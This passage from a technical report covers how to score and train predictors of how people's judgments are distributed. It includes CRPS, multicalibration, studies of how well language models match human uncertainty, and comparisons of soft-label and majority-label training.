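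One vote per question is enough to measure average calibration. Suppose a predictor gives "true" a probability of 0.7 for each of 1,000 statements, and one person judges each statement. If about 700 of the answers are "true", the predictor is calibrated at 0.7. The noise in individual votes largely averages out because the test uses only the overall share of "true" answers, which has a standard error of about 0.014.

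However, the same 700 votes could arise either because every statement splits people 70/30, which would make each forecast exactly right, or because everyone agrees that 700 of the statements are true and the other 300 are false, which would make each forecast wrong. Collecting only one vote per statement cannot distinguish these cases, no matter how many statements are used.

A second vote per statement can distinguish the two situations. In the first, two random people agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the statements, and in the second they always agree. More generally, if y₁ and y₂ are two people's independent answers (1 for "true", 0 for "false"), the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) has expected value (f − π)², the squared error of the forecast share f relative to the actual share π. Its average over the statements is about 0 in the first situation and 0.21 in the second. The researcher who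 commented on Jessica Hullman's post proposes "higher-order calibration" for settings like this.

Two votes still provide very little information about any particular statement. Checking whether the forecast for the Portman claim is right to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 votes on that claim, since a 95 percent margin of error is about two standard errors.

In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (2024), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme suggest asking two or three people for the probability that one sentence is true given another, instead of asking 100 people to choose a label. To compare the answers with a model's output, they combine the model's probabilities for the three labels into one number, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0. A forecast of 0.5 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for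 contradiction becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58.

This method ranked five models, one of them with an untrained output layer, in the same order as ChaosNLI's 100 votes did. But it gives only a lower bound on the true error. For the best model, the bound was 8.4 percent and the true error was 14.4 percent. The conversion loses much of the information in a forecast. A forecast that is certain of "neutral" becomes 0.2, and so does one that puts 0.2 on entailment and 0.8 on contradiction. The method also mixes up two of the uncertainties from the first section, people's own doubts and the disagreement among them. I think it is useful for finding bad models with little effort, but it can't show that a model has the right spread.

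### Scoring a forecast of one person's probability

When the target is a probability that Alice reports rather than a vote, a single answer from her is more informative. The predictor should then output a distribution over the numbers she might report.

The simplest check is interval coverage, which measures how often a person's report falls inside a range containing, say, 80 percent of the forecast's probability. If only 60 percent of the reports fall inside, the forecasts are too narrow. When people can choose only certain values, there may be no range with exactly 80 percent, so one should compare the coverage with the probability the forecast actually assigned to the range.

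Coverage has the same weakness as calibration. A predictor could reach 80 percent coverage by giving the range from 0 to 1 for four fifths of the questions and a range certain to miss for the rest. One should therefore also report the width of the ranges, or use a score that combines coverage and width.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. The first section described it in terms of average distances. An equivalent formula makes it easier to see why it works:

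CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that Alice reports x or less, y is her actual report, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The squared term is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will she report x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds x. If the forecast is split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and she reports 0.9, the error is 0.5 at every threshold between those values and zero elsewhere. The score is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, the same as before.

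Squaring the difference is essential because it makes the score strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting show that if one integrates the absolute difference instead, the best forecast puts all its probability on the median, however uncertain the forecaster is. The total variation distance has the same flaw.

If several people report a probability for the same question, replacing 1[y ≤ x] with the share who reported x or less compares the forecast with all of their reports. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the result the integrated quadratic distance. It is k-proper for every k, so it works even with two or three reports.

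### A test on the 2018 Fermi data

The data that Ought published would allow the calibration test that the 2018 experiment lacked. It could work as follows:

1. Hold back a fifth of the roughly 6,200 slow judgments, about 1,240. As in the original experiment, remove the same person's medium judgment on the same question from the training data.
2. Have each model give a probability to each of the 20 values that a volunteer could choose. All the methods except the Bayesian regression would need a new output for this.
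3. Compute the average CRPS of each model, and the coverage and width of its 50, 80 and 95 percent ranges.
4. Compare the models with a forecast that always gives the overall distribution of slow judgments.
5. Estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole people and whole questions, because answers from one person, or to one question, aren't independent.

The fourth step is a harder test than comparison with the constant 50% forecast that Evans and colleagues used as their baseline. Suppose for simplicity that people reported only 0, 0.5 or 1. The constant forecast had a squared error of 0.138, so about 55 percent of the reports would be 0 or 1. If these were split equally between 0 and 1, the overall distribution would have a mean of 0.5 and therefore the same squared error. But its CRPS would be 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the constant forecast. A model could therefore beat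 the constant forecast on CRPS just by learning that people tend to give round, confident answers, without using any information about the question.

The shape of the forecasts would also matter. The volunteers' answers bunched near certainty and near 50 percent, so a bell curve centered on 75 percent would put most of its probability on values they seldom chose.

With 1,240 judgments, the standard error of an 80 percent coverage rate would be a little over one percentage point if the judgments were independent, and somewhat larger in practice. That is precise enough to detect serious overconfidence across the whole dataset, but not to check each person separately, because many volunteers answered only a handful of questions. Because fast and slow judgments were so similar, a good result would show only that a model can predict answers after four minutes of thought.

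### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a predictor gives "true" a probability of 0.7 for each of 1,000 political statements. Half are easy statements that 90 percent of people call true, and half are hard statements that only 50 percent call true. Overall, 70 percent of the answers are "true", so the predictor is perfectly calibrated at 0.7. But its probability is 20 points too low for every easy statement and 20 points too high for every hard one. Users who consult it about hard statements most need its confidence to be right, and the opposite errors on easy statements don't help them.

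Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen list of groups. It requires that

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p and X is in group g) = p

for every probability p that the predictor uses and every group g on the list. In practice one allows a small error and ignores groups that are too small to measure. The groups can overlap, so a statement may count as "about the economy", "by a senator" and "longer than 30 words" at once, and the predictor has to be calibrated within each of them. It isn't enough for the average forecast in a group to equal the average answer, because a predictor could still be overconfident at 0.9 and make up for it at 0.1.

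This partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute over grouped measures. Ordinary calibration is multicalibration with a single group that contains every question. If every question is its own group, multicalibration becomes what Baan's group demands, a correct share for each question. Most useful tests use groupings between these extremes, and the number of votes determines how fine the groups can be. For example, 20 groups and ten levels of probability make 200 combinations. Collecting 100 votes for each gives a standard error of up to 0.05 and takes 20,000 votes if the groups don't overlap. That is still far fewer votes than asking 100 people about every question would require, because the votes within a group can come from different questions.

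Evaluators have to group the questions without looking at the answers used for grading. If "hard" means "questions that the model got wrong", the model will look overconfident on hard questions no matter how good it is, as people did in some early studies of the hard-easy effect. Sorting questions by how evenly people voted creates a similar problem when there are few votes. Five people will sometimes agree by chance on a question that divides the population, and a perfect forecast then looks underconfident. Evaluators can avoid this by using some of the votes to sort the questions and the rest to grade the forecasts.

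Even with well-chosen groups of questions, a predictor can be wrong about groups of people, as with the comment that 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would call offensive. Multicalibration can also cover groups of people, but only if the predictor's input identifies who is answering. The predictor can then forecast 0.9 for a reader from the first group and 0.3 for a reader from the second, and one can check each forecast against votes from the reader's group.

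## Whether current language models match human uncertainty

Off-the-shelf language models mostly match human uncertainty poorly. They tend to be slightly less certain about questions that divide people, but their answers vary much less than people's do. They do better when asked to estimate how people's answers are distributed, or when fine-tuned on human answers. Most of this evidence comes from small models, or from larger ones that have since been replaced.

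### How to get probabilities out of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a question about the Portman claim offers A for "true" and B for "false", a researcher can get the probabilities of "A" and "B" from a single call to the model. However, companies often don't reveal token probabilities for their best models. The probabilities are also less informative for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because those steps may already have determined the answer.

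Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers without reasoning first and its tokens are sampled from its own probabilities (a temperature of 1), the counts are a noisy estimate of those probabilities. With 200 calls, the standard error is at most about 0.035. For a reasoning model, the counts also reflect how its reasoning varies between calls. Researchers who want to simulate a population often add a persona to each call, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit.

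Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. The model writes these percentages as text, and they needn't match its token probabilities. For example, a model could give "true" a token probability of 0.99, answer "true" in 99 of 100 calls, and state that 60 percent of Americans would say "true". These numbers are consistent because only the 60 percent is an estimate of how Americans would answer. A judgment predictor should output that estimate, but many studies measure the token probability or how often the model gives each answer.

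### Are models less certain where people disagree?

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested two versions of each model, a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version. The human data came from 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, 504 reading-comprehension questions, and 8,724 questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach. For each question, the researchers compared the entropy of people's answers with several measures of uncertainty based on the model's token probabilities.

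The correlations were generally positive but weak to moderate. They were clearest on the general-knowledge questions, where the best measure for Google's Gemma 2 9B reached 0.32. On reading comprehension they appeared only for some models, and on the *Family Feud* questions they were very weak. When the models had to answer the general-knowledge questions without a list of options, hardly any measure correlated significantly with people's response times. Larger models got more answers right but didn't match human uncertainty any better.

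The same models were often well calibrated about whether their own answers were correct. On the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less by at least one measure. Moore and colleagues conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, whose error was between 0.21 and 0.23. However, the human figure averages the gaps on individual questions, so opposite errors can't cancel, while ECE lets them cancel among answers with similar confidence. The people also never stated their confidence, so the researchers inferred it from the entropy of the group's answers or from response times.

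Correlations are similarly weak when models infer emotions from text, even for somewhat newer models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, for each of which three to five people chose one or more of 28 labels, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. Four models without special training for the task labeled every comment 40 times at various temperatures. The entropy of their labels correlated with the entropy of people's labels at 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa, the much smaller model from 2019, reached 0.47 after fine-tuning on comments from the same collection.

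These numbers are hard to interpret. With at most five annotators per comment, the human entropy is a noisy estimate, which probably lowers all the correlations. Part of RoBERTa's advantage may come from memorization, if some of the 2,000 comments were in its training data. Each answer can also contain several labels, so entropy reflects the number of labels per answer as well as the variation between answers. A model that answers "anger and annoyance" 40 times has an entropy of one bit, although its answer never changes. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.22 even at temperature zero, where its answers should hardly vary, so comments that express more than one emotion may account for much of that correlation.

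The models also disagreed with people about comments on which all the annotators agreed. Their distance from the human labels on these comments was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). So part of the mismatch is about which label applies, not how uncertain people are. The models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as realization. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human distributions overall, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the model chose "neutral" more often than people did, which avoids large errors.

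More capable models have the same difficulty with everyday inferences. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of each of 210 inferences from 0 to 100. For example, they read that there had been an accident on the highway and rated how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times.

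The models agreed with people about outcomes that people found very likely or very unlikely. But they rarely gave ratings near 50, so they did badly on items that people placed in the middle of the scale. Their ratings also varied too little. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings were less spread out than people's on every one of the 210 items. In follow-up tests on 30 items, Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies:

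- At higher temperatures, models often produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's.
- Personas, whether they described a person's background or personality, had limited effects.
- Allowing more reasoning never changed a model's median rating significantly.

Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but not as close as a new group of people.

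The human ratings came from different people, while each model's ratings came from asking it 30 times. One person rating the same item 30 times would probably also vary less than a crowd. The narrow spread therefore shows that a model's repeated answers are a poor substitute for different people's answers, but it doesn't prove that the model is overconfident. This difference in sampling doesn't explain why the models avoid the middle of the scale.

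The models seem to respond to human disagreement in ways that their ratings don't show. They tended to write longer reasoning for items that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.30 for GPT-5, and only 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models' activations (the numbers they compute internally) predict human uncertainty better than their outputs do. Moore and colleagues recorded the activations for each general-knowledge question and used linear regression to predict the entropy of people's answers from them. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions correlated with human entropy at about 0.6 on questions left out of the fitting, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure.

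The result suggests that one could build a predictor of human judgments more easily from a model's activations than from its answers. It doesn't show that the model represents human uncertainty but fails to express it, because the regression was trained on human answers and the output measures weren't. Activations also contain information about a question's subject and wording, from which the regression could learn which questions people find difficult.

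### Simulating a population or describing it

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They usually write a hundred or more personas, ask the model to answer once as each, and count the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared this with asking the model for the distribution directly, using 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys. The table gives the average total variation distance from Pew's results.

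| Model | One answer from each of 100 personas | The same, with varied prompts | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

(Qwen2.5's last figure covers only the 82 questions for which it returned a distribution, and Llama's covers 96.)

GPT-4o's stated distributions were less than half as far from Pew's results as its simulated respondents were. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because a random sample of 100 people would typically be off by 0.08 or less on a five-option question. But the stated distributions were still off by 0.22, which is considerable.

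The simulated respondents did badly because each persona nearly always gave the same answer when a question was repeated. The researchers asked GPT-4o 20 questions as each of five personas, 50 times each, and in 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona its answer never changed. This is a problem because the personas specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party, and people who share all six still disagree, even though any one of them may give the same answer every time.

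Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 70 percent of the Democrats and 60 percent of the Republicans would answer yes to a question. If a model gives every persona the most common answer in its party, it predicts that everyone will say yes. The true share is 65 percent, so the forecast is 35 points too high, even though the model correctly predicts the majority answer in each party.

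GPT-4o couldn't produce the right variation even when the prompt specified it. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. Raising the temperature wouldn't help much. In the 70/30 test, the raw score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B, which makes the odds about 2.5 million to one. To get odds of 70 to 30, one would need a temperature T with

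14.75 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85,

so T would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Yet when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, GPT-4o was off by an average of only 0.03 across five such distributions. The lists weren't random, since ten lists for the same distribution had their items in almost the same order. The model was apparently writing items in the right proportions instead of drawing 20 times. When the list had only one item, the problem was as bad as before.

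Jang and colleagues note that *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) had already reported that models were better at describing a group's opinions than at sampling from them.

Asking a model to state the distribution of answers may work less well for unfamiliar populations. Pew publishes its survey results, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If nobody has surveyed a population, one can't check in advance whether the stated distribution is accurate.

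Some simulations also need a separate answer from each persona, for example when the personas will later talk to each other. For such simulations, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call. This made personas less predictable and reduced GPT-4o's distance to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to those in Pew's data, so the added variation wasn't just noise.

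### Predicting one person

Calibration is easier to test when the target is a single person's action. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used models' token probabilities for "like" and "dislike" to forecast how users of a Luxembourgish news site would react to a comment. The models received 3 to 71 of the user's earlier reactions. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 people. The baseline in the first row of the table uses the share of likes among the user's earlier reactions as its forecast.

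| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's earlier share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | – | – | – |

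Before fine-tuning, both Ministral models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. A constant forecast of 0.61 would do slightly better, scoring about 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, because 61 percent of the reactions in the dataset were likes.

The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but also more overconfident. Its average confidence was about 0.74, 0.20 above its accuracy. That gap accounts for its whole ECE, so the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

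The untuned models still captured some useful information about the users. The 3B model's probabilities were at the wrong level, but it gave a randomly chosen like a higher probability than a randomly chosen dislike 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the simple baseline.

The untuned 8B model became more accurate but less confident with longer histories. This is an improvement for an overconfident model, although it concerns Schwager and colleagues. According to their fitted trends, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank by about 0.23 from the shortest histories to the longest.

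The calibration of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was not tested, because Google doesn't make the necessary token probabilities available. Asking the model the same question repeatedly, or asking it to state a probability, would have given at least a rough estimate of its calibration. The evidence on calibration in this task therefore comes from two small models of the same family, working mostly in a language with about 400,000 native speakers.

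Centaur is a much larger attempt to predict individual behavior. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning a Llama model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. The main measure was the likelihood the model assigned to people's choices, which amounts to log loss. A better score shows a better fit, but not whether Centaur is calibrated.

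### Why the match is poor

Instruction tuning is probably part of the explanation. It usually includes a stage that rewards the model for answers people prefer. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever a randomly chosen rater prefers its answer. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

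which is highest when q = 1. This is the linear score from the first section again, and it encourages the same exaggeration. A model trained this way should always answer A, even though it would describe the raters correctly by answering B 40 percent of the time.

Jang and colleagues used five artificial distributions, such as the 70/30 choice between A and B, to measure the effect of tuning. OLMo 2's developers published the model after each stage of its training. Its average distance from the five distributions rose from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

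More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, without instructions, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one. The researchers also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the Qwen2.5 base model in steps of a quarter, keeping the prompt the same. The distance grew with every step, reaching 0.46 with the full change and 0.52 when they added another quarter.

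However, rewards for preferred answers can't be the only cause. The public description of the tuned version of Mistral 7B mentions only training on example answers, yet that version had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Such training might have a similar effect if each request in the data comes with a single good answer. The base models weren't reliable either, and were off by about 0.2 on average in all three families compared.

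Moore and colleagues found that tuning also made models match human uncertainty less well on real general-knowledge questions, by nearly all their measures. On many measures, the tuned models were less calibrated about their own correctness than their base versions, but tuning improved some of the calibration measures when the questions had no answer options.

Models may also be certain because they encode facts that people don't know, such as the latitudes of Rome and New York. But this can't explain the failures on Pew's opinion questions or on Kamath's inferences, which have no correct answers. Knowledge also doesn't seem to be the main problem in Moore's results, because the match was no better on the *Family Feud* questions, which ask only for opinions, and it didn't get worse as larger models got more answers right. But the models in that study were all small, and knowledge could matter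 more for stronger models on factual questions.

Prompts might also misrepresent the population. To test this, Jang and colleagues built new personas for each question from a random sample of the people who had answered it. GPT-4o's distance from Pew's results was 0.48 with these personas, no better than the 0.46 with generic ones. The new personas matched respondents on six attributes, and matching more might help.

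A more basic problem is that the prompts often don't ask the model to predict people's answers. Inoshita and colleagues asked which emotions a text expressed, and Moore and colleagues asked for the answer to the question. A model can do both perfectly without indicating how people would split. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the population, the error fell by half. So the wording of the prompt may matter about as much as anything else to someone who only needs a forecast of the population. But wording doesn't explain why a model told to answer A 70 percent of the time answers A every time. Instruction tuning is the better explanation for that.

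A lack of information about people's opinions doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o's simulated respondents failed. Across questions, the error in the model's stated distributions was almost uncorrelated with the error in its personas' answers (0.008). Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than the personas' answers were, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

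### The newest models

None of these studies measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 match the spread of human answers. The comparisons of base and tuned models stop at 13 billion parameters. The most capable models compared with detailed human data are GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kamath and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 of their items, and it typically gave an item the same rating in all 30 calls. They left it out of their main comparison because it seldom produced any reasoning before answering.

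Some evidence suggests that newer models vary their answers more when asked to, though not consistently. On the five artificial distributions, Jang and colleagues' figures average 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer, 73, in only 11 percent of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time. All three newer models could write lists with almost exactly the right proportions. But these tests involved no human answers, so they show only whether a model can follow a distribution that the prompt specifies.

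Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested even newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, partly on the everyday inferences that Kamath and colleagues used. But Jhang treated the human ratings as background and didn't grade the models against them.

In a separate experiment, Jhang gave a model problems that each had a mathematically correct probability. Asking for several estimates with weights raised the model's average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. The increase came from asking for the weights, since using them to average the same estimates made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the advantage of stated distributions, which describe shares of a population, because the estimates here were guesses at one correct number. But it is a reason to test each way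 of asking before relying on it.

The simulated Korean deliberation described earlier comes closest to testing a late-2026 model against human opinions. Its agents, built on models such as GPT-6-sol, didn't reproduce the real panel's opinions.

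## Training and correcting predictors to match human uncertainty

Most of the models in the last section had not been trained on the spread of people's answers. A developer who has human votes can either train the model to output the share of votes each answer received, or leave the model unchanged and fit a small correction to its probabilities, as temperature scaling does. Correction is much easier, since it needs only the model's stored outputs and sometimes just a few hundred questions. But it can't add information about a question beyond what those outputs contain.

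### What each kind of label teaches

Take the earlier example in which 60 of 100 people judge that one sentence follows from another, 30 choose neutral and 10 see a contradiction. The soft label for this question is 0.6/0.3/0.1, and the majority label is 1/0/0. For a target t and a forecast f, cross-entropy (the log loss on which classifiers usually train) is

loss = −Σ_c t_c log f_c.

If the target is the human answer distribution π, the loss splits into two parts:

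−Σ π_c log f_c = −Σ π_c log π_c + Σ π_c log(π_c / f_c).

The left part of the sum is the entropy of the votes, which the forecast doesn't affect. The right part is the KL divergence from the forecast to the votes. Because log x is never greater than x − 1,

Σ π_c log(f_c / π_c) ≤ Σ π_c (f_c / π_c − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0,

so the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if f_c = π_c for every answer. The model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the human shares.

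Suppose the developer has just one vote per question, from a randomly chosen person. That person picks answer c with probability π_c, and the loss is −log f_c. The expected loss is −Σ π_c log f_c, as before, so the best forecast is the same. With majority labels, the loss is always −log f for the most popular answer, so the best forecast gives that answer a probability of 1. The table shows the losses for three forecasts, using natural logarithms.

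| Forecast (follows / neutral / contradicts) | Loss on vote shares, or on one random vote on average | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.02 |

In practice, training on single votes is riskier than this suggests. A large network trained on a few thousand questions can memorize that one person answered "neutral" and predict that answer with near certainty. Single votes work when the model has to treat many questions alike, so that the votes on them average out.

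A model trained on majority labels can still be uncertain, but only about which answer most people will choose. If it learns to recognize questions that always split 60/40 in the same direction, it becomes certain of the majority answer, and its prediction no longer reflects the 40 percent who chose the other one.

### Vote shares against majority labels

*Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three datasets. The first was the SNLI and MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The second was POPQUORN, which contains 3,700 texts that people rated for politeness, with an average of 6.7 ratings each. The third was 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs, sampled so that divisive ones were well represented. The researchers used existing models to turn each text or image into a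 list of numbers, and trained only a small network on those numbers. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority | KL, soft | Entropy correlation, majority | Entropy correlation, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10H, selected | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
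| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Soft labels brought the models closer to people on every dataset without a significant loss of accuracy. Networks trained on majority labels also started to overfit earlier. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32 percent on the photographs and by 13 and 16 percent on the other two datasets, an average of about 20 percent. The paper wrongly gives the average as 32 percent.

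These results leave open whether the human votes were necessary. Majority labels make models too confident, so perhaps any method of making them less confident would help. A free method is to soften the labels, as in the earlier comparison of measures. This is known as label smoothing, and it mixes a fixed uniform share α into every label:

target for answer c = (1 − α) × (1 if c is the majority label, otherwise 0) + α / K,

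where K is the number of answers. With α = 0.3 and three answers, every question gets 0.8 for its majority answer and 0.1 for each of the others. If this worked as well as a hundred votes per question, nobody would need to pay for the votes.

Kohli tested five values of α between 0.05 and 0.5 with DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter language model already trained to judge inferences. Kohli trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI questions and tested it on 467 others. The table divides the test questions into thirds by how evenly people had split, and gives the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the votes.

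| Training target | Clear questions | Middle third | Divisive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did better than real votes on the divisive questions, where a nearly even forecast is roughly right, but its error was more than twice as large on the clear questions. None of the five smoothing strengths noticeably improved the entropy correlation. For a second model, RoBERTa, the correlation was at most 0.37 with smoothing, compared with 0.62 with vote shares.

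Splitting the Brier score into parts, as the first section did for Alice's ten statements, shows the same thing. Smoothing with α = 0.3 lowered the miscalibration part from 0.033 to 0.012 but hardly changed the gain from telling questions apart (0.160 to 0.161). Vote shares improved both, to 0.005 and 0.171.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the labels. Kohli's model, trained on majority labels, had an entropy correlation of 0.49 on ChaosNLI, compared with 0.28 for Singh and colleagues' model, trained on soft labels. Kohli adjusted all of a network that had already been trained on the task, whereas Singh's group trained only a small network on general-purpose inputs. Good labels can't compensate for inputs that make it hard to detect when a question is ambiguous.

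### How many votes training needs

Most datasets have far fewer than 100 votes per question, so Kohli retrained the model on random subsets of the votes to find out how many are necessary. Each percentage is the share of the improvement from majority labels to 100 votes that a subset achieved.

| Votes per question | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
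|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.48 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.57 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.59 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.61 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.63 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.65 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |

Even three votes are much better than a majority label for estimating the vote shares roughly, but they are a poor measure of how divisive a question is. The entropy of three votes correlates with the entropy of all hundred at only 0.44, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty.

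Kohli found a similar pattern on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. Three ratings gave 90 percent of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62 percent of that in entropy correlation. Kohli calls this replication exploratory because the two experiments differ in several other ways.

Some of the disadvantage of small samples can be avoided. Small samples often miss a rare answer, and training then pushes its probability towards zero. To prevent this, Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three answers before computing the shares. Ten votes then gave almost the same KL divergence as a hundred (0.137 against 0.136), but entropy correlation didn't improve significantly.

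These numbers are probably a little optimistic. Kohli always used all hundred votes on each question in a separate set to decide when to stop training, which a developer with a small budget couldn't do. The experiment also kept the number of questions fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with money for 20,000 votes should buy ten votes on each of 2,000 questions or one on each of 20,000.

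### How a standard correction makes things worse

A developer who can't retrain a model can still correct its output, but the majority label is a bad target for this too. In Tao and colleagues' toy example, people split 70/30 on one of three clusters. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the usual expected calibration error (ECE) but raised the error measured against a randomly chosen person's answer.

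Suppose the model gives the more popular answer in the third cluster a probability of 0.8, although only 70 percent of people choose it. The majority label is always the popular answer, so the model appears to be right 100 percent of the time with a confidence of only 0.8. Temperature scaling treats this as underconfidence. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 makes probabilities more extreme. In a choice between two answers, it would turn odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 4^(1/0.62), or about 9.4 to 1. This raises the probability to 0.90 and doubles the model's error from 0.10 to 0.20.

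Tao and colleagues generalize this. When the temperature is fitted to majority labels and the model's top answer is the majority label, lowering the temperature always lowers the loss on that question, no matter how many people disagreed. Every divisive question therefore favors a lower temperature. When the temperature is fitted to vote shares, this stops once the model's confidence matches the share of people who chose the answer. Fitting to majority labels therefore makes the temperature too low whenever the model's confidence on the divisive questions exceeds the level of agreement among people.

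Most networks are so overconfident that even a temperature fitted to majority labels is above 1, which flattens their probabilities. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the fitted temperature on CIFAR-10H was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. In a two-way choice, a probability of 0.99 would become 0.91 at the lower temperature and 0.81 at the higher one.

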